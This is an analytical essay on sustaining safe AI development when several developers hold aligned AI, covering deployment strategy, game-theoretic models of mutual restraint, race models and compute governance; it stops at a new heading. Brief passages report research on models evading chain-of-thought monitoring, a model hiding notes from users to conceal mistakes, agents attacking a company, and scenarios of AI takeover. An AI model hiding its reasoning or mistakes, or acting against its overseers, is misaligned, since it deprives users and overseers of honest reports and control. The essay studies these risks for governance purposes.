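# Keeping AI development safe over time when several developers have aligned advanced AI

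## What remains to be solved when several developers have aligned AI

AI alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend. Discussions of the risks of advanced AI tend to start with this problem because a very capable system with unintended aims could do great harm. Solving it would still leave other risks. Companies in more than one country are competing to build advanced AI, and a method that makes one company's system safe does not stop a rival from declining to use it or an owner from using a system to do harm. Developers and governments would have to address these risks largely through incentives, inspection and law.

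Here, an aligned AI is one that reliably does what its developer intends. If asked to find weak points in a power company's software, it reports those it finds, and it doesn't exploit them or hide gaps in its search. The same system would shut down the power grid if its developer wanted that, because an aligned AI can serve harmful intentions as well as good ones. A developer is a company or state project able to build AI at or near the frontier, which is the most capable AI at a given time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek. A world is multipolar if several independent developers hold advanced AI, and unipolar if only one does. Nuclear weapons went from unipolar to multipolar in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended a four-year American monopoly.

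Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, mostly on specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, and under twelve days on 100,000 such chips running continuously. A project of that size is hard to hide because it needs buildings, electricity and a chip supplier.

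Precautions such as testing, security and occasionally holding a system back require developers to give up time, money or capability, so every developer has a motive to skimp on them. Defection means breaking an agreed precaution to gain an advantage, openly or in secret. A safe equilibrium is a lasting state in which no developer gains by dropping its precautions and no outsider can build a catastrophic system unnoticed. Suppose two companies agree to test each new system for six weeks before using it. A company that skips the tests gains six weeks. If the other company would notice within days, and the offender would then lose its supply of new chips for a year, it would lose more than it gained by skipping the tests, and the agreement could last with little goodwill on either side. If nobody could notice, the agreement would depend entirely on goodwill.

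### The deployment problem

In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022), who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguished the alignment problem from a non-technical one he called the deployment problem. This is the problem of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own. He analysed it using a nearcast, a scenario in which the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. In this scenario, an imagined company called Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. An imagined agency called IAIA, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body, tracks such projects and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous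 ones.

If Magma acts, its system may turn out to have aims of its own, but if it waits, a less careful company may go first. Karnofsky later likened this position to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. His scenario has three phases with fuzzy boundaries.

In Phase 1, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment and protects its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the system, from theft. It looks for deals with other companies to ease the pressure to race, which could include a merger or letting rivals take shares in Magma so that they profit from its success. It also freely shares information that would help anyone be safer, such as evidence on which alignment methods work. IAIA monitors the companies, with their permission if it is a nonprofit and with legal backing if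 it is a regulator. Magma and IAIA share some findings only with cautious parties, because an incautious reader can often use a safety result to make a system more powerful.

Phase 2 begins when Magma has its aligned system but careless projects elsewhere still threaten to deploy dangerous ones. Magma uses the system for defence, such as finding and patching security holes before a hostile AI can exploit them. It makes its alignment methods cheaper and easier to use so that others will adopt them, and keeps improving its own systems so that the safe ones stay ahead. IAIA uses those systems to track dangerous projects. If all this looks insufficient, Karnofsky would have governments consider drastic measures, up to threats of force.

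By Phase 3, the risk that anyone deploys misaligned AI is very low. Many actors probably have advanced, aligned AI, and the main danger is what people do with systems that obey them. A world in which several developers have aligned AI is somewhere between Phase 2 and Phase 3, because careless projects still exist alongside them.

Karnofsky's scenario optimistically assumes that Magma and IAIA both intend good and do good, and that each sees the other that way, though he allows that real relations could be worse. Even so, two forecasters who extended the scenario in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* put the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25 per cent (range 10 to 50) and 56 per cent (range 42 to 78). These estimates are judgements and include the risk of misalignment, so they do not show how much danger would remain once alignment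 works. Karnofsky expected a good deal to remain. Even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, he expected a nerve-wracking situation, because so many players might skip the extra effort.

### Alignment as a recurring problem

Karnofsky expects a series of alignment problems, for systems of different capability, rather than a single moment when somebody solves alignment. Developers take enough measures to make catastrophe unlikely for a particular system in a particular application, then use that system to find measures for a more capable one. A developer whose current system is aligned may have no idea how to align the next.

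Recent work gives some reason to expect the later problems to be harder. Developers now monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write, since both abilities would make this monitoring less useful. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, could increase a model's control over what it wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

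New abilities also arrive without much warning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers track progress by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it regards as transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. It was not obvious beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

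These problems are harder for several developers than for one. With each new generation of AI, every developer must choose whether to wait until somebody can align it or go ahead, while watching rivals who face the same choice. Developers may trust each other somewhat after years of good conduct, but making the next system safe could require far greater sacrifices than any they have made so far.

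In late 2026, developers are some way from being able to align their best systems, though a year earlier they looked closer. Evan Hubinger (evhub), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he was very worried about future ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anonymous testimony deserves some caution, but OpenAI's own publications point the same way. *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a test environment that seemed realistic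 to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* reports OpenAI's view that the industry has not yet worked out alignment and monitoring well enough. It also describes six cases of misconduct by OpenAI's models; in one, a model wrote itself hidden notes to conceal mistakes from users. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a set of lectures by a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that no proposed fix can yet be relied on, and cites the summer's attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Evidence from today's systems can therefore show how well the tools for keeping order work, but it shows little about how aligned systems would behave.

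### Four ways safety can fail after alignment works

Even if the technical work succeeds and several developers have systems that do what they intend, an outsider may still build an unsafe one. The outsider could be a small group, a state, or a capable developer that does not follow the others' rules. In late 2025 DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation, though DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Users can easily strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot recall it. Transformer thought v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but worried that a future model released this way would be.

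Competition can also lead developers who know how to be safe to take fewer precautions, even if none of them is reckless. Company A would prefer to go slowly but fears that company B will not, B fears the same of A, and both hurry. Transformer regretted that the DeepSeek release strengthened the argument for American companies to cut corners, since holding back one more dangerous model seems to achieve little if such models will exist anyway. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that their executives would choose profit over safety, though they were not describing decisions already taken. Spokespeople for the two companies pointed to stricter requirements at OpenAI and a delay in training a recent model at Anthropic.

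An aligned system can also serve someone who intends harm, and alignment makes that person more effective. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a small present-day example of software doing what its users asked. After its release, it was found to be able to generate child sexual abuse material, and although it was eventually withdrawn from distribution, copies still circulate widely. With far more capable systems, the person or group intending harm may be the developer itself, or a government, using obedient AI to seize power.

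Aligned AI systems could still fight each other on behalf of rivals. In a hypothetical case, two governments each have AI that does exactly what they intend. One comes to believe that the other is months from a decisive military advantage and orders its systems to disable the other's data centres. The other has instructed its systems to retaliate. The result is a war in which every system works as designed. Karnofsky places this danger in Phase 3, when he thinks several actors might make credible attempts to become a permanent global hegemon.

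### Three proposed tools

Compute governance means tracking, allocating or restricting chips to govern the AI that people build with them. Karnofsky raises the possibility of chips with features that let others monitor their use, or even shut them down. Rivals could grant each other access to those features, much as states under the Treaty on Open Skies let one another's observation aircraft fly over their territory. Compute governance is the main tool against an outsider, who cannot train a very large system without a very large number of chips. It also eases competition, since a developer that can see how much its rivals are training need not speed up out of a mistaken fear that they are racing ahead. It is less effective once somebody has published the weights of a dangerous model, because running a copy takes far less compute than training one. Checks on chips alone would also fail to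 catch someone who directs AI toward harmful ends from a lawful data centre.

Automated monitoring would use AI systems to watch large AI projects for signs of danger. Developers might agree, for example, that each may use its own AI to inspect the others, provided that the AI is built to disclose only relevant information. This would let developers verify, from evidence rather than trust, that the others keep agreed rules. Such monitoring would directly help with competition. It would help with the harmful master and preparations for war only if the monitor reports to someone the master does not control, and it would not help with undiscovered projects. The closest existing practice is inspection by human assessors. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-level access. In November the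 company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge, because the assessors receive only some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use.

Safety procedures are a developer's written rules on testing, security, monitoring and when to slow or stop. Company leaders can adopt them without waiting for a treaty, and if enough leaders do, competitive pressure eases somewhat. But a leader who means harm will ignore them unless someone else can enforce them, and an outsider never adopted them. Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would replace separate procedures with a shared commitment not to cross agreed limits until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity would be an awkward measure for this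 purpose because, as Pachocki acknowledges according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, developers measure it on different data and it misses advances made outside pretraining.

None of these tools settles a dispute between armed states, but they can give each side better information about the other and perhaps more time, which helps when the dispute is based on a mistake.

### Two rival answers

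Some would prefer that one project, ideally a careful one, take a commanding lead in advanced AI and stop the others. A leader far enough ahead can spend months on safety without fear of being overtaken, and it has no competitors whose conduct it must verify. Having only one holder could also lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten holders had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent a year. Whatever the figures, a single holder would carry less risk than the ten together, so long as it was no more dangerous than each of them. Transformer drew a related conclusion from the DeepSeek release: if China cannot be trusted to act responsibly, there is a stronger case for American controls on chip exports, and for trying to stop Chinese AI development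 altogether. It nonetheless ended by calling for international agreements.

A single holder of advanced AI might well be more dangerous than any one of ten. It would have no equal, so nobody could correct its leaders if they used their power harmfully. A lead is also hard to judge from outside and hard to keep. A rival that expects to be shut out permanently has reason to race harder, steal the technology, or attack while it still can, so trying to end the competition could lead to its worst phase.

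Others hold that nobody should build such systems, aligned or not. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that people have no good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, because there would be very strong pressure to hand the future over to it and every known alternative looks worse in some way. He also sees no reason to think that anyone could align it, so he finds it close to insane to keep trying to build it. Some American politicians also oppose building it. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a congresswoman's call for a ban on superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of 20 years in prison for anyone caught developing it. Christiano, who considers the risk of an AI takeover exceptionally high, asks only for a slowdown now, until there is enough security and governance for a sharper one later.

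The usual objection, which Magma raises, is that careless developers will go first if careful ones abstain. A ban that covered everyone would meet this objection, but somebody would have to enforce it, which would again require tracking chips, finding hidden projects and responding to violations. A ban would also forgo large benefits, for instance in medicine, if alignment did turn out to work. But it would be easier to verify than careful development, because inspectors would need to establish only whether a large training run was taking place, not whether the people in charge were taking enough care.

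## Testing whether mutual restraint can hold

Under either a ban on advanced AI or an agreement to develop it carefully, each party may gain by breaking its word. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test whether developers would comply out of self-interest. The test requires estimating what a developer gets if everyone keeps the agreement, if it alone cheats, and if the agreement collapses. Nobody can measure these payoffs for advanced AI, so the numbers here are illustrative, but they show which quantities matter most.

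### One round

*Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, describes two companies that can each take a risky action. The action triples a company's own payoff but has a one-in-two chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it gets 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average, while the safe company averages 0.5. If both take it, the risks are independent, so they escape disaster a quarter of the time and each averages 0.75.

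Each company does better by taking the risk, whatever its rival does. It gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the rival is safe, and 0.75 instead of 0.5 if the rival also takes the risk. So both take the risk and get 0.75, when both could have had 1 by being safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because safety is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. A company that spends money on avoiding disaster bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it spends too little.

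The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on companies and governments in the real market. A country may hesitate to slow its own industry if it thinks others won't slow theirs. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that depend on a common AI provider and compete with each other partly on safety. They generally invest more in it than they would if they coordinated, although competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. The increase is plausible for faults that customers notice and blame on the seller, but less so for a catastrophe that affects everyone. The *International AI Safety Report* notes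 that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Whether the race for advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely it is to end in disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, supposes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome. With probability d it causes a catastrophe and everyone's payoff is −D. Otherwise its builder gets a prize worth W. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A developer that builds while its rival holds back can then expect (1 − d)W − dD. This is negative, and so worse than also holding back, if d is greater than W/(W + D). The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

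Above the threshold, each developer does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by building if the other builds. They therefore need assurance more than penalties, and a good deal of it. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for smaller game if they doubt the others. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Successful alignment brings d close to zero, so developers with aligned AI are probably in a prisoner's dilemma even if they were in a stag hunt before.

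### Many rounds

Developers choose repeatedly whether to keep the agreement, so one that cheats now can suffer for it later. A period is the time between one check and the next. In each period, a developer gets a payoff of c if everyone keeps the agreement, t if it alone cheats, and p once the agreement has broken down, where t > c > p. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer puts on the next period. At δ = 0.9, a payoff one period from now counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff today. Let q be the chance of detecting a cheat in any period, and suppose that detection ends the agreement for good.

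A developer that cheats once gains t − c immediately. With probability q it then loses c − p in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

t − c ≤ qδ(c − p)/(1 − δ)

Rearranging gives the minimum chance of detection:

q ≥ (t − c)(1 − δ)/(δ(c − p))

The same condition also deters a developer from cheating in every period until it is caught. The threat of retaliation is credible because, once restraint has broken down, each developer does best to cut precautions when its rivals are cutting theirs.

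If t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1, a detection chance of about 11 per cent is enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. The figure is this low because a developer that cheats gains 2 once but risks losing 2 in every later period, and patient developers give those later losses nearly full weight. At δ = 0.6 the required chance rises to 67 per cent. At δ = 0.4 the formula gives 150 per cent, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. The required chance also depends on the payoffs. In the example of the two companies, t is 1.5, c is 1 and p is 0.75, so each loses only 0.25 a period if restraint breaks down. They would need a detection chance of 22 per cent at δ = 0.9, and even certain detection would not be enough at δ = 0.6.

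*Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) applies a similar repeated game to AI developers and requires δ to be at least (t − c)/(t − p). This is the condition above when detection is certain, and it gives a minimum of 0.5 for the example payoffs. But the paper also assumes that an audit catches a cheat only 80 per cent of the time, which raises the minimum to 0.56. Audits are also random. If a developer expects one every four periods, its chance of being caught in any period is 20 per cent and the minimum rises to 0.83. The formula therefore sets the minimum δ too low under the paper's own assumptions.

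False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose an honest developer has a 5 per cent chance in each period of setting off an alarm that ends the agreement. Restraint is then worth less because the agreement may collapse anyway, and cheating raises the risk of collapse only from 5 per cent to the chance of being caught. At δ = 0.9, the chance of catching a cheat must rise from 11 to 21 per cent to deter cheating. This is one reason to prefer penalties milder than permanent collapse for a first or doubtful offence.

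Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, doubts that repetition can help much. This preliminary working paper lists five conditions that together make coordination failure structural: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, the result is worse for everyone than cooperation, and enforcement faces serious obstacles. Dasdan finds all five in AI development. He also thinks AI is harder to control than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that states have managed to control, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, verification is harder and entry is cheaper. He cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence, since both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons.

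Armies already at war are a poor guide to how companies and states will behave while they are at peace and could lose it. In the example above, an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to sustain cooperation, which contradicts Dasdan's further claim that repeated games can do so only if actions are perfectly observable. His other requirements, patience and an unlimited number of rounds, are harder to dismiss. If everyone knew which round would be the last, everyone would cheat in it because no penalty could follow. Expecting this, they would also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first.

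### A prize that could end the contest

Many people expect the contest over AI to end with one developer gaining a lead so large that nobody can ever challenge it. This possibility acts like a low δ, because the weight a developer puts on the next period depends on both its patience and the chance that the contest continues. Suppose a developer with δ = 0.9 comes to believe that each period there is a one-in-three chance of somebody winning for good. Its effective δ is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 11 to 67 per cent. If the chance of somebody winning is five in nine, the effective δ is 0.4 and no level of detection deters it. Penalties are future losses, so they have little effect on a developer that expects the contest to be over before they are imposed. This calculation assumes that cheating doesn't change the chance of the contest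 ending. If cheating also makes the developer more likely to win, it has even more reason to cheat.

Whether restraint holds therefore depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that technological leads in AI disappear within months, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If no lead lasts, no single victory ends the competition, and δ stays high. But the figures cover a period when leaders were selling products, not trying to disable their rivals, so they don't rule out a leader using a short advantage to make itself permanently safe from competition. A developer that wrongly expects a final victory also has as much reason to cheat as one that expects it correctly.

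### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

Formal models of races show how far developers might cut precautions if no agreement holds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each have a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does.

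If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Lowering s by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Lowering s also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone.

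Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For a few example values, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Capability range (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
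| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

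Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. Once teams know their own strength, however, learning their rivals' can either raise or lower the risk, as the last two rows show.

A later model in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) helps explain why. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, and accurate information corrects the mistake. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which also lowers the risk. But two states that learn they are nearly level may cut safety drastically. This makes revealing capabilities more dangerous in a very decisive race, where a small lead in performance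 greatly increases the chance of winning.

These results are consistent with the case for detection in the repeated game, where q is the chance of learning whether a rival has kept a rule. The race models concern how strong the rival is. An inspection that confirmed that a developer had completed its safety tests, without revealing how well its model performed, would raise q and reveal little about the developer's strength. Compliance and strength are hardest to separate for rules about the size of training runs, because the size of a run is evidence of both.

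Armstrong and colleagues' model is a limited guide to agreements. It describes a single race, so nobody can punish a reckless team later, and it assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. It still shows what a breakdown might look like, and therefore how low p could be.

### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two rival states that can wait and learn about a dangerous technology before using it. Both start with limited knowledge, and in each period each has some chance of moving up a level of knowledge, to a maximum of level three. At any time a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it reaches level two, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster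 that harms both states. A state at level three has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Each state gets −1 from a disaster, −e if it loses and 0 if it wins, with e less than 1, so both would rather lose than have a disaster.

In this model, safety research can increase the overall risk. In one case, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster per use, both states can hold back for now, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. If research lowers the chance to just under 17 per cent, each state uses its most powerful version immediately. Each use is now safer, but the states take the risk more often, so the race as a whole is more likely to end in disaster. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes. Further improvement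 from that point does reduce the danger, because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

A close race can be safer than one with a wider gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard will hold back if it is only moderately hostile or has little chance of winning. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind will gamble, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning and waiting does not. If it catches up, it can compete using a version of the AI it understands better, which lowers the shared risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard, and suggest that reducing the hostility may work better.

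Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which everyone receives a method that makes AI safer at low cost. Companies then use the whole benefit to improve performance, so the risk doesn't change. The group thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise the total risk in practice. It also finds that an improvement always helps if developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, and that large improvements are more likely to help than small ones.

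Fully successful alignment would be a very large improvement, equivalent to level three for that system, and would leave little risk of accident to compensate for. Risk compensation is a greater concern for the next, more capable system, because developers may have only a partial solution for it and good reason to feel confident.

### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Most of the race models imply that having few developers is safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, splitting them among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds.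 Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects that reaching AGI would do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from another's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). When there are fewer companies, giving each one more resources can make it safer, because it can spend more on both speed and safety. A company that convincingly commits to going slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down.

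These models are mainly about accidents. Another argument favours having several holders of advanced AI as protection against whoever ends up in control. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that the future will belong to one superintelligent AI rather than many, which they call the polarity problem. To show why the answer matters, they suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be friendly. If a large number survive, about 10 per cent of them will be friendly, and humanity will have powerful allies. They tentatively conclude that many is safer than one, but accept that long wars between AI systems, with people as civilian casualties, could reverse this.

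Whether ten AI systems are safer than one depends on whether one friendly system can protect people from the rest. If each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one of the ten is friendly is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If one friendly system is enough, ten systems are therefore much safer than one. But if a single hostile system is enough to destroy everyone, ten are much worse, because the chance that all ten are friendly is one in ten billion. Independence is also doubtful, because systems built by similar methods may share the same flaws. If either all ten were friendly or none were, the chance of having any friendly system would return to 10 per cent.

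Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give reasons to think that one AI system might eliminate its rivals. In their basic model, the first AI eliminates the second if it can attack in less time than its lead plus the time the second needs to defend itself. Someone who expects the lead to last months, and attack and defence to take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. If the lead averages 15 days, attack 30 days and defence 3 days, the chance is only about 0.3 per cent. A two-month lead, which sounds short in the software market, could be decisive if an attack took a week. Attacking is less attractive when there are more than two systems, because the attacker has to defeat all of them, and when it is uncertain who is ahead.

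Their systems pursue goals of their own, whereas the systems here do what their developers intend. The 10 per cent would have to represent the chance that a developer means well, which is presumably higher but just as hard to verify. When systems are aligned, accidents are a weaker reason to want few developers, and the danger of a malicious or power-seeking owner is a stronger reason to want more than one. Members of a small group could still watch one another and agree on penalties more easily than members of a large one.

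### What alignment changes

A good alignment method lowers the safety tax, the term *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses for what a developer gives up by deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. Part of what it gives up is time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which the chance that AGI is aligned is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the development time and λ is the rate at which alignment work succeeds. Doubling λ halves the time needed to reach any given chance of alignment, so a developer that keeps to the agreement gives up less. In the repeated game, this moves the payoff from mutual restraint (c) closer to the payoff from breaking the agreement (t).

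Alignment also weakens one reason to keep the agreement, which is each developer's fear that a race with unreliable systems could kill the developers themselves. If the systems are reliable, a breakdown does less harm, so p moves closer to c. The table shows the minimum chance of detection for each change alone and for both together.

| Case | t | c | p | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
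| Original example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11% | 67% | impossible |
| Cheaper precautions | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4% | 22% | 50% |
| Less fear of breakdown | 5 | 3 | 2 | 22% | impossible | impossible |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 3 | 11% | 67% | impossible |

With these numbers, the two effects cancel exactly. Either effect could be larger with other numbers, so alignment alone does not guarantee that restraint becomes easier. Alignment is more likely to help when fear of accidents contributed less to the original agreement.

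Aligned AI leaves competition intact. Developers will still want the same customers, and states the same military advantage. Alignment may also increase the gain from cheating, because an unreliable system might turn on its owner, whereas an aligned one benefits whoever controls it. But restraint can last among fierce rivals if they would lose more than they gain by breaking the agreed precautions. Two companies can compete for every customer and still both protect their models from theft, block dangerous uses and wait for tests before training a more capable system.

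The objection does show that somebody has to supply the deterrent that fear of accidents used to provide. Better monitoring raises q, and penalties lower p for the offender. Rivals can also raise c by sharing the benefits of restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can enforce itself because the laggard loses access to the discoveries if it cheats. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is within certain ranges, so a pact that works today may fail as the gap changes.

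## Tracking and limiting computing power

In the repeated game, developers keep an agreement only if cheating carries a fair risk of discovery. Hardware is the easiest trace of a large AI project to find, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through it. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make them. Large stocks of chips can be detected, suppliers can refuse to provide them to a buyer, and engineers can measure how much computing they do. All four properties still hold for the largest projects in late 2026, though less firmly than in 2024.

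Frontier projects should stay easy to detect if they keep growing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that a training run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The run would take the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip, the usual yardstick) and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Smaller projects are much easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that training DeepSeek's R1, a strong model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could do that in 46 days. They would draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary data centre.

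Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, so chips are easier to restrict than algorithms, which nobody can withdraw once published. But restricting sales does not necessarily stop buyers from renting. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips because Chinese companies could apparently rent time abroad on chips they could not lawfully buy.

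Engineers can estimate the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The other is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by about six. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. If a developer's two figures disagree, an inspector can ask why. The count is as reliable as it was in 2024, but it is now a poorer guide to what a system can do because developers get some of their gains by letting a finished model compute for longer.

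Chip-making is more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Belfield notes that each product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three, all in the United States or allied countries. China is building its own supply chain, but Belfield thought in 2024 that independence was years if not decades away, and China still buys foreign equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from selling less advanced equipment to China.

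### Setting a threshold

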